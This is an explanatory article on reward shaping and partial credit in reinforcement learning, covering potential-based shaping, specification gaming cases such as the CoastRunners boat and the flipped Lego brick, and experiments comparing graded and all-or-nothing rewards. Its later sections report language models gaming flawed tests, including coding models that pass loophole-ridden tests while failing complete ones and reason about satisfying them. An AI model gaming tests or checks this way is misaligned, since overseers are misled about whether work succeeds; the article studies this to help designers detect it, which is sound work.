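The proof requires the last potential in every attempt to be zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example where it isn't. An agent can leave through one of two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for the first exit and 100 + 10γ for the second. With γ = 0.99, these are 990 and about 110, so the agent learns to choose the exit with no real reward. The same happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

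Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the final move, but found that this only moves the problem to the previous step. The states just before the two exits can have unequal potentials, and the agent would keep that difference. Setting the final potential to zero works because it removes whatever potential the agent has built up.

The rule applies whenever an attempt ends, including at a time limit. The same state can have a potential of zero if time runs out there and its usual potential if the agent passes through it.

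The designer may also want to change the potential during training, perhaps because the agent has improved its estimate of which states are promising. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this if each move uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters, so that the terms still cancel. But many training programs store past moves and reuse them later. If such a program updates a stored shaping reward using a new potential only for the state the agent enters, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee doesn't apply.

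### The same effect from different starting estimates

For the simplest learning methods, adding a potential has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping rewards, while the other receives only the original reward but starts with its Q-values (estimated returns) for each state *s* raised by Φ(*s*).

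After each move, Q-learning shifts its estimate *Q* by a fraction of an error, which is the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected before. For the agent with shaping rewards, the error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

The second agent has no shaping reward, but its estimates are higher by Φ(*s′*) in the new state and by Φ(*s*) in the old one, so its error works out to the same expression as the first agent's. Given the same experience, both agents therefore make the same updates, and their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(*s*). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so if the agents choose by comparing actions, they are equally likely to take each one.

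Koenig and Simmons studied two cures for the exponential wait, a penalty for every step and optimistic starting estimates, and the equivalence shows that they are essentially the same. If the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the potential is 0 at the goal and 1 elsewhere, then each step before the goal earns a small penalty of 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and arriving earns 1 − 1 = 0. By Wiewiora's theorem, this penalty has the same effect as starting every estimate at 1.

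Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential acts like pessimistic starting estimates and can bring back the exponential wait, even though the best policy hasn't changed. The proof of this equivalence covers agents that keep their estimates in a table. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it holds for neural networks, where changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others.

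### What makes a potential useful

The most informative potential is the highest return the agent could achieve from each state. In the corridor, these values are 0.970, 0.980, 0.990 and 1 on the squares leading to the goal. Every correct step then earns exactly 0 and a step back from the second square earns about −0.02, so each reward immediately shows whether the action was right. But a designer who already knew these values would not need to train the agent.

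In practice, designers can use rough estimates. Klassen describes one that Ng and colleagues built for a grid where each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction, with a penalty of 1 per step. Their potential is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, which estimates the remaining penalty. In a harder version, the agent must pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential depends on how many it has collected. In both cases, the designer must know roughly what counts as progress.

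Even a perfect potential can fail to help within a realistic amount of training. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent the best possible potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but when they all started at 1 or at −1, it had not settled on the best policy after 100,000 steps. When the estimates start at 1, every action at first turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all, possibly many times. When they start at −1, a wrong action tried early looks better than the right one it hasn't tried, so the agent keeps repeating the wrong action.

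Müller and Kudenko fix this by adding a suitable constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. The added constant can cause trouble at the end of an attempt, where the potential must still be zero. In a version of the grid with a penalty for every step, some agents kept returning to a square where they had once run out of time, because stopping there had earned a large shaping reward. Other runs learned the task very quickly. The theorem still held, but it only guarantees that shaping preserves the ranking of policies, not which policy the agent will have found when training stops.

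Discounting can also make the immediate reward for progress negative. If the corridor were 200 steps long and the potential still rose by 0.1 per step, a forward step from square *k* would earn 0.099 − 0.001*k*, which is negative past square 99. A step back would earn even less, but an agent whose estimates start at 0 would still lower its estimate for the correct action at first.

On a real engineering problem, potential-based rewards may help more with tuning than with learning speed. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues found that these rewards barely sped up learning for a humanoid robot compared with ordinary shaping, but were easier to tune because the results depended less on how large the designer made them.

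### How a hint reduces the search

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) set out in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* to calculate how much training a good hint can save, which the shaping theorem does not cover. Their agent receives a rough guess at the best return available from each state. The true value is at least as high as the guess and at most β times as high. For example, if β is 1.5 and the guess is 0.4, the true value lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

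The method gives the agent a bonus for trying actions it has rarely tried, as many exploration methods do, but shrinks the bonus where the guess is low. It also caps the agent's estimate for any state at β times the guess. Suppose the agent could get 0.9 by going right, while going left leads only to states worth at most 0.6. After a few tries, the agent stops going left and never has to explore the places it could reach only that way.

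Gupta and colleagues measure learning by *regret*, the total amount by which the agent's attempts fall short of the best possible return. The main term in their upper bound on regret grows with the square root of the product of the number of attempts and the number of states that the hint cannot rule out. Based on this term alone, halving the number of those states roughly halves the number of attempts needed to reach a given average shortfall.

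Experiments tested the hint in small mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. It helped most in a double corridor, where the agent starts in the middle and can learn to ignore the half without the goal. It helped much less in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Guesses with β of 1.2 or 1.5 performed about equally well, but very inaccurate ones slowed learning.

In these results, the hint affects the bonus and the cap on estimates while the original reward stays the same, so they don't directly measure the effect of adding γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward. The bonuses shrink as the agent gains experience, so it still ends up learning the original task. Gupta and colleagues also note that designers rarely use potential-based shaping. Most write rewards by hand from their knowledge of the task and accept that these may change the best policy.

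### Why the extra reward cancels in language-model training

With γ = 1, as is usual for language models, the added reward is simply Φ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*). Suppose a designer adds it after every token and sets the potential to zero at the end of the answer. If the original reward for answer *i* is *r*_i and the starting state, the prompt, is *x*, the new total is

$$r_i' = r_i + 0 - \Phi(x) = r_i - \Phi(x)$$

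GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, so Φ(*x*) is the same for the whole group. Subtracting it from every reward lowers the group's mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. The advantages are therefore

$$A_i' = \frac{\big(r_i - \Phi(x)\big) - \big(\text{mean}(r) - \Phi(x)\big)}{\text{std}(r)} = A_i$$

For example, if four programs earn all-or-nothing rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the prompt has a potential of 0.3, subtracting the potential gives totals of 0.7, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3. The advantages are still 1.73 for the first program and −0.58 for the others. The potential also cancels in RLOO, a related method that compares each answer with the average of the others. If all the answers fail, their totals are still equal and the model still learns nothing from them.

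Potential-based credit can matter only if the training method uses the rewards for individual steps. Suppose the potential is the model's chance of finishing correctly, which is 0.5 at the prompt. One answer goes wrong immediately, and the chance falls to 0. Another gets nine steps right, which raises the chance to 0.9, and then makes a fatal mistake that lowers it from 0.9 to 0. The step rewards total −0.5 for both answers, and GRPO treats them alike. A method that used the reward for each step could reinforce the first nine steps of the second answer and discourage only the tenth.

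PPO, an older method, uses a separate model to estimate the expected reward from each state. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) explains that GRPO and RLOO avoid the computation this model requires by comparing answers within a group.

Step-by-step credit keeps the theorem's guarantee only if each token's score includes all the rewards that follow it. From any point in an answer, those rewards add up to the final reward minus the potential at that point. That potential is fixed before the model chooses its next token, so it doesn't favour one token over another. If the method scores a token only by the immediate change in potential, the later terms can't cancel, and errors in the potential can make the model favour the wrong tokens.

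The theorem therefore cannot cover partial credit that changes GRPO's advantages. The graded reward that Clay and colleagues used on the competition problem worked because it gave some wrong answers a higher reward than others. A pass-rate reward does the same, because a program that passes eight of ten tests still has its reward of 0.8 when the attempt ends.

Partial credit doesn't necessarily change the best policy. If a model can learn to pass every test every time, doing so earns the maximum under both the pass-rate and the all-or-nothing reward. But the two rewards can rank imperfect models differently. Suppose one model writes a fully working program half the time and otherwise passes no tests, while another always passes eight tests out of ten. The all-or-nothing reward gives them averages of 0.5 and 0, while the pass-rate reward gives them 0.5 and 0.8, so training with the pass-rate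 reward would favour the second model, even though it never produces a working program.

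## How does a reward that can be partly earned come apart from the goal?

Most hand-written partial credit lacks the safeguard of the shaping theorem, under which an agent gives back whatever it earned for unfinished work. An agent that keeps its partial credit can sometimes earn more by leaving the task undone. It may collect the same credit repeatedly, earn credit for a subgoal without reaching it, or stop when it has earned the easy credit and the rest of the task is hard. These failures are part of a broader problem. By 2020, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, in *Specification gaming*, had gathered around 60 examples of agents that satisfied a specification literally without doing what the designer wanted.

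### Collecting the same credit again

In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on that score. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It turned in a wide circle, timing each pass to hit the targets as they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

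A bonus for finishing might not help, for the same reason that shuttling earned more than arriving in the corridor. Suppose the course has 40 targets and finishing earns as much as hitting another 100. A boat that hits every target and finishes earns the equivalent of 140 targets, but a boat that keeps circling and hits three targets per circle passes that total on its 47th circle.

The targets were the game's own scoring system, and OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Krakovna and colleagues call the targets a shaping reward, but OpenAI had not added them to help the agent learn.

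### Turning the brick over

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds, or 150 time steps. With a reward of 1 for stacked bricks and 0 otherwise, the agent never learned the full task. They therefore added credit for the earlier stages:

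| Stage | What the program checks | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The fingertips are close to the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

The check for grasping uses the brick's height rather than the position of the fingers, because a brick stays 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. While designing the rewards, Popov and colleagues at one point measured the height from the wrong place on the brick, and the agent learned to flip the brick over to collect the grasping reward. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the program measured the height of the brick's bottom face, which is at the top when the brick is upside down.

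The mistake is easy to fix once someone notices it. But each rewarded stage needs its own check, so partial credit gives the designer more chances to make such a mistake. A check for the finished stack can also be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a full description of the stack would have to require the red brick to be the right way up, with its bottom face aligned with the top of the blue one.

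### Stopping halfway

Popov and colleagues also trained an agent that picked up the brick but did not stack it. Stacking the brick would have meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

Suppose the agent is holding the brick with 100 steps left. If it keeps holding, it earns 100 × 0.25 = 25. If it stacks the brick, it might earn nothing for 10 steps and then 1 per step for the remaining 90. Stacking is clearly the better choice for an agent that can do it reliably. But if a failed attempt knocks the brick out of reach, an agent that succeeds with probability *q* can expect only 90*q*, so trying pays only if

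$$90q > 25, \quad \text{or } q > 28\%$$

An agent that is just learning to stack succeeds much less often than that. Practising lowers its return, so training makes attempts rarer, and the agent may never become good enough for stacking to raise its return. A policy that stacks would still earn the most reward, but the agent can't reach it by small improvements.

Popov and colleagues fixed this by adding more partial credit, a reward that rose smoothly from 0.25 to 0.5 as the held brick approached its place on the other brick. Agents rewarded only for reaching and grasping had learned to grasp but got no further, while agents given the full set of rewards learned the whole task.

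Popov and colleagues also found a way to avoid partial credit. They started new agents' attempts at random points along the successful attempts of an already trained agent, so some began with the task almost finished. A reward only for stacking was then enough, and every new agent learned the task within a million steps. This method requires a human or machine that can already show at least part of the solution.

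### Thirty experts and a grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well experts write rewards for a task much simpler than controlling a robot arm. The task, called Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a 4-by-4 or 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls that block some of the paths. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

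The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward equal to the task metric | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Participant P25 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Participant P23 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. More than half were PhD students, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. In a one-hour session, each chose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent ranked in the top ten on the task metric.

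Nobody needed partial credit, because all the available algorithms could learn from the task metric itself, but 97% of the participants added some. Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under each submitted reward and compared its score on the task metric with the best possible score. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards led to the intended behaviour. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did, which means 16 of the 30 participants had written a reward whose best policy was not the one they wanted.

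### Why P25's agent keeps drinking

P25 explained aloud that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, and being both is worst, so it gets −1. Of the two states in between, P25 considered being only hungry better than being only thirsty. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though each judgement sounds reasonable.

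The arithmetic is easiest to see in the 4-by-4 grid with the food nine steps away. An agent that keeps drinking is hungry but never thirsty, and earns 0.3 per step (assuming that each drink keeps thirst away for that step). The alternative is to walk to the food, eat until thirst returns, which takes ten steps on average, and walk back:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total | Same steps spent drinking |
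|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Eat, neither hungry nor thirsty | 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.7 |
| Eat as thirst returns | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 0.3 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 | 2.7 |
| Drink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 | 8.7 |

This trip is lucky, because the agent reaches the food without becoming thirsty only 39% of the time (0.9⁹) and otherwise has to turn back without eating. Even successful trips earn less than a third as much reward as drinking, although the task metric gives this trip a score of 10 and drinking a score of 0.

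Subtracting the same amount from all four of P25's reward values until being hungry became a punishment would not help. Every attempt lasts 200 steps, so the change would lower every policy's return equally. Only the differences between the values matter. In P25's reward, an agent that isn't thirsty gets 0.7 more per step when it isn't hungry, and a hungry agent gets 1.3 less per step when it is thirsty. In the task metric, those differences are 1 and 0.

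P23's reward has a similar flaw that shows only in some layouts. Drinking earns 0.5 per step, while by the same arithmetic a successful trip earns about 0.67 per step if the food is three steps away and 0.48 if it is nine steps away. This agrees with Booth and colleagues' finding that the reward works when food and water are in adjacent corners but leaves the agent at the water when they are in opposite corners. A designer who tested only the adjacent layout would see the intended behaviour and miss the flaw.

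Booth and colleagues blame a mismatch between how people write rewards and how agents use them. In the session transcripts, 83% of the participants assigned numbers by asking how good it is to be in each state. The agent maximises the sum of those numbers over the whole attempt, so its behaviour also depends on how long it can stay in a state and what it must go through to reach a better one. Only 30% of the participants mentioned anything like this. One, P23, remarked that an agent might collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food.

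### A good reward for one learner can be bad for another

In a separate survey of 24 experts by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Trial and error tests a reward with a particular learning algorithm and settings, and the result may not hold for other algorithms or settings.

To measure this, Booth and colleagues gave each of the four states one of nine values between −1 and 1, left out combinations that were obviously wrong, and trained Q-learning agents on the remaining 5,196 rewards. They ranked the rewards by how well the agents did on the task metric during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, is 1 if they agree on every pair of rewards, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

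| What changed | τ |
|---|---|
| Discount γ from 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Discount γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Discount γ from 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that the two rankings agree on 53.5% of pairs, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Some of the disagreement must be noise, because each score averages only ten agents. But repeated tests confirmed some very large differences. One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, its agents were satisfied for between 5,000 and 20,000 steps of training with γ = 0.99, and for between 87,000 and 102,000 with γ = 0.8.

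Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had tried, and τ ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For two of the algorithms, PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task metric, which gives no partial credit. Participants also sometimes abandoned good rewards. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

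This result comes from one small grid world, where the task metric was unusually easy to learn from. On a task like brick stacking, where the agent learned nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, leaving out partial credit would have been the worse mistake. The experts' errors are still relevant to other tasks, because they occurred in a simple environment with a reward defined by only four numbers.

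### When can an increase in the proxy never do harm?

A more careful designer might hope to find a simplified reward that is always safe to increase. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a reward exists. Let *J*₁(π) be the average return of a policy π under one reward, and *J*₂(π) its average return under another. The two rewards are *hackable* if the set of policies under consideration contains some π and π′ with

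$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy reward and the true reward are *unhackable* on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises one return while lowering the other. Raising the proxy return might then leave the true return unchanged, but can't lower it.

Two kinds of proxy pass this test trivially. A constant reward passes because all policies score the same. A reward that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does also passes, which is why potential-based shaping is safe. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other proxy passes.

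Suppose a robot must pack and label a parcel. The true reward is 1 if the robot does both and 0 otherwise, because an unlabelled parcel won't arrive and a label without a parcel is useless. The proxy reward gives 0.5 for each part.

| Policy | True reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Do neither | 0 | 0 |
| Pack only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Label only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Do both | 1 | 1 |
| Do both a quarter of the time, otherwise neither | 0.25 | 0.25 |

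Among the first four policies, no switch raises the partial credit and lowers the true reward, so the pair is unhackable. Adding the last policy makes it hackable, because switching from that policy to "pack only" raises the partial credit from 0.25 to 0.5, but the robot no longer sends any parcels.

The same trick works against almost any proxy if the agent can choose at random. If two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant, some policy must be best under both, because otherwise the best policies for the two rewards would form a reversed pair. Some policy is worst under both for the same reason. An agent can flip a weighted coin at the start to choose between these two policies, and by changing the weight it can reach any return between the worst and the best.

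Any other policy π scores the same as a mixture that plays the best policy with some probability, α under the first reward and β under the second. If α and β differ, a mixture with a probability halfway between them scores above π under one reward and below it under the other, so the ranking reverses. For "pack only", α is 0 under the true reward and β is 0.5 under partial credit. The halfway mixture, shown in the last row of the table, does both parts a quarter of the time.

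So α must equal β for every policy. Both rewards then place each policy at the same fraction of the way from worst to best, which means they can pass the test only if they rank all policies identically.

This argument uses a coin flip that the agent remembers for the whole attempt. Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for agents that choose each action at random based only on the current state. The result still holds if the designer considers only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only those that are almost deterministic. A language model samples its words at random, so the theorem covers its policies.

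The result changes if the set of policies is finite, as it is when there are finitely many states and the agent must always take the same action in the same state. Skalse and colleagues showed that every true reward then has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided the policies don't all behave alike. Other proxies can still be hackable. Suppose a robot must clean three equally important rooms, and its policies differ only in which rooms they clean. Rewarding it for only two of the rooms is unhackable, but rewarding it for only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave things out only if together they matter no more than any single thing the reward includes.

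### Do more capable agents exploit a proxy more?

A theorem about which policies exist doesn't show which ones an agent will find. Krakovna and colleagues expected correct rewards to matter more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID, giving insulin and playing the video game Riverraid. They trained neural networks whose sizes varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

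In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more of the proxy reward and less of the true one. In four of those, the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In one of the traffic tasks, cars join a motorway from a slip road. The true reward is for short journeys, while the proxy is for a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway kept their speed. This raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

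In most cases the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated across attempts, so a positive correlation doesn't show that a proxy is safe. However, four of the nine proxies caused no such decline as networks grew. One rewarded the Riverraid plane for surviving longer and shooting less, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some of the five failures are also debatable. In the insulin task, the larger network reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure only because the true reward was defined as the cost to a poorer patient.

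Recent work on language models has produced mixed results. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs, giving partial credit for the fraction of tests passed. They deliberately left loopholes in the test program, and used a complete set of tests, which the models never trained on, to measure whether the programs worked. By the end of training, about 65% of the answers from a 14-billion-parameter model passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. Larger models also began to reason explicitly about the flawed tests and how to satisfy them, which suggests that size may help a model find loopholes.

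In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that larger models exploited a flawed reward less. Their models looked at an image and a question and had to decide whether to answer or refuse. A crude reward scored mainly the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. Under this reward, the share of responses that a much larger model classified as reward hacking fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. Comparing the response with a reference answer lowered the rate at every size, to 11.9% at 32 billion. Yao and colleagues then added credit for describing evidence in the image, which the program checked by looking for keywords. This gave the models something else to fake, and the rate rose at all four sizes, to 14.1% for the largest model.

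A third result shows no clear effect of model size. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak model graded medical answers against a list of criteria. As training went on, a stronger panel of graders rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak model newly marked as met. That share rose by about 25 percentage points whether the model being trained had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters, although the larger models gave better answers by the panel's standards.

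Tests of finished models give mixed results as well. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 large programs, from a file parser to an operating system. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test. The stronger agents did better on the hidden tests, but all of them scored lower there than on the visible ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it must be lack of skill, since a weak model can try to make two features work together and fail.

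*ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids that ambiguity by using coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated in 54% of one set of tasks, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that 13 models exploited shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of runs. Of two DeepSeek models built on the same base, the one that had learned mainly from worked examples exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, and the one trained by reinforcement learning alone did so in 13.9%.

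Most of these results fit the explanation that a more capable agent is better both at finding loopholes and at doing the work. Larger models exploit a loophole more when it takes skill to find, as it did on the motorway, but have less need of it when it is easy and the honest solution is hard, as with refusing to answer a question about an image. Thaman's results fit too, because models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. But none of these experiments varied the difficulty of the loophole separately from the difficulty of the honest solution, so the explanation remains a guess.

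### When an imperfect proxy is good enough

OpenAI acknowledges in its account of the boat race that imperfect proxies often work well. Skalse and colleagues also note that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked, because their definition counts every reversal, including those that involve behaviour no agent would happen to find. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on dishes and very well on human welfare, but designers needn't worry that training it to wash dishes will lead to that policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest that designers limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

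Whether it helps to limit optimisation depends on which policy earns the most. In the parcel example, doing both parts earns the maximum under both rewards. The robot could get stuck after packing, but more training may fix this. In the boat race, the agent scores highest by staying in the lagoon. A mediocre agent that follows the course and hits targets along the way would serve the designer better than one that earns the highest score, so the designer would want to stop training early.

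In the main training run by Beigi and colleagues, stopping early would have made a large difference. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 0.86. The turning point was not visible in the training reward. Switching the reward to the complete tests at about step 180 cut the hacking rate from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. But when Beigi and colleagues later switched back to the flawed tests, hacking returned to 25% of answers in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time, so the period of good behaviour had not erased what the model had learned.

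Over-training can also be nearly harmless. In the medical experiment, the panel scored the final version of the model at most 1.8% lower than the best version from any point in training, even though the weak grader's mistakes had become much more common.

Limiting the search for a good answer raises the same issue as limiting the training. Zhao and colleagues let their coding agents keep revising their programs against the visible tests. The gap between their scores on the visible and hidden tests didn't close with more revisions, and for some agents it widened. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap also grew by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

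An imperfect proxy can therefore work well if the task metric improves along the path that training takes and the designer can tell when it stops improving. The designer can't tell this from the proxy alone, and extrapolating from smaller models is risky because the true reward in the experiments of Pan and colleagues sometimes collapsed with little warning. The designer has to measure the task metric separately, but that measurement can take too long or give too little information to train on. A slow, periodic all-or-nothing check on a few hundred attempts can show when to stop training on partial credit.

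## Which reward trains the better agent when both are tried on the same task?

Several teams have trained copies of one agent on the same task, some with an all-or-nothing reward and some with a graded one. Neither reward was consistently better. The all-or-nothing reward did better for choosing which database columns to use, and for robot arms once the training method could learn from failed attempts. The graded reward did better for a customer-service agent. For programming contests, partial credit sped up early training but didn't improve the final result.

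### Learning from failures without partial credit

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to learn from failures while keeping an all-or-nothing reward. It illustrates the problem with a puzzle much like the lock with 20 switches. The agent sees a row of *n* bits and a target row, flips one bit per step, and receives −1 at every step until the rows match. A Q-learning agent with a neural network solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits. Adding the new method raised the limit to 50 bits, which allow about a million billion different rows.

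The method needs a policy that takes the target as an input, so that one policy can learn to reach many targets. Imagine a robot that tries to hit a puck so that it stops 60 cm away, but the puck stops at 45 cm. The training program then does three things:

1. It saves every step of the attempt with the target of 60 cm and a reward of −1.
2. It saves a second copy of the same steps with the target changed to 45 cm, and recalculates the rewards. Once the puck has reached 45 cm, the reward is 0, because the puck is on target.
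3. It trains the agent on a random sample of saved steps, including both copies and earlier attempts.

The second copy is an accurate record of how to reach 45 cm, because the target affects how the robot hits the puck but not how far the puck slides after a given hit. The training method must be able to learn from actions the agent chose for a different target, as Q-learning can. Because a neural network tends to produce similar outputs for similar targets, practice at 45 cm also helps with 60 cm. As the agent improves, it reaches harder targets by accident, so the relabelled tasks get harder too.

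Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot arm with three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a spot beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The reward was 0 if the object was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise. The agent learned all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. It needed some help with lifting, so half of the training attempts for that task started with the box already in the gripper.

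Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the all-or-nothing reward with rewards based on distance:

$$r = \lambda\,|g - s|^p - |g - s'|^p$$

Here *g* is the target, and *s* and *s′* are the object's positions before and after the step. The agent is penalized for the remaining distance when λ = 0 and rewarded for the progress it made in that step when λ = 1. It failed to learn any of the three tasks with any of these rewards, whether or not the program relabelled its attempts.

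They suggest two reasons. The distance rewards differ greatly from the condition for success, which is only that the object ends up close enough to the target. These rewards also punish clumsy attempts, and some agents learned not to touch the box at all.

A graded reward can penalize a robot for experimenting. Suppose a box is 20 cm from the target, the penalty is the squared distance, and an untrained robot's push moves the box 5 cm in a random direction. The average squared distance after the push is 20² + 5² = 425, compared with 400 if the robot leaves the box alone. Until the robot can aim, every push therefore lowers its reward on average. Under the all-or-nothing reward, the robot gets −1 whether or not it pushes, so experimenting doesn't lower its reward.

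This result doesn't rule out graded rewards for robot arms. Popov and colleagues had already used a more elaborate graded reward to teach a simulated arm to stack bricks. Andrychowicz and colleagues point out that successful rewards for such tasks are usually more complicated than the ones they tried.

A year later, *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) compared both rewards with and without relabelling, running each combination five times per task. It used similar arm tasks and added a simulated hand with 24 joints that had to turn a block, an egg or a pen. With relabelling, the agent did best with the all-or-nothing reward, although this time it could also learn from the graded one. Without relabelling, the graded reward was usually easier to learn from, but on many of the hand tasks the agent learned nothing from either.

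Plappert and colleagues give two reasons why the all-or-nothing reward did better with relabelling. The agent has to estimate its future reward, which is easier when it only needs to tell success from failure than when it must also predict distances and angles. The graded reward also favours moving straight towards the target, when it may be better to get a proper grip first.

Relabelling suits tasks where almost any outcome could have been the target. A program that fails its tests rarely does something else a customer would have wanted, so in coding the designer still has to decide whether to reward failures.

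### Partial credit for passing some of the tests

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained three language models on 3,521 programming problems. They trained each model once with a reward for passing every test and once with the pass-rate reward, and kept all other settings the same. Each training run made 768 updates, and each update used 64 problems with 16 programs per problem. For one model, they repeated the comparison with RLOO in place of GRPO. They then measured how many of 403 new problems the models could solve in one attempt (pass@1) and within 16 attempts (pass@16):

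| Model and method | Pass@1, all-or-nothing | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, all-or-nothing | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

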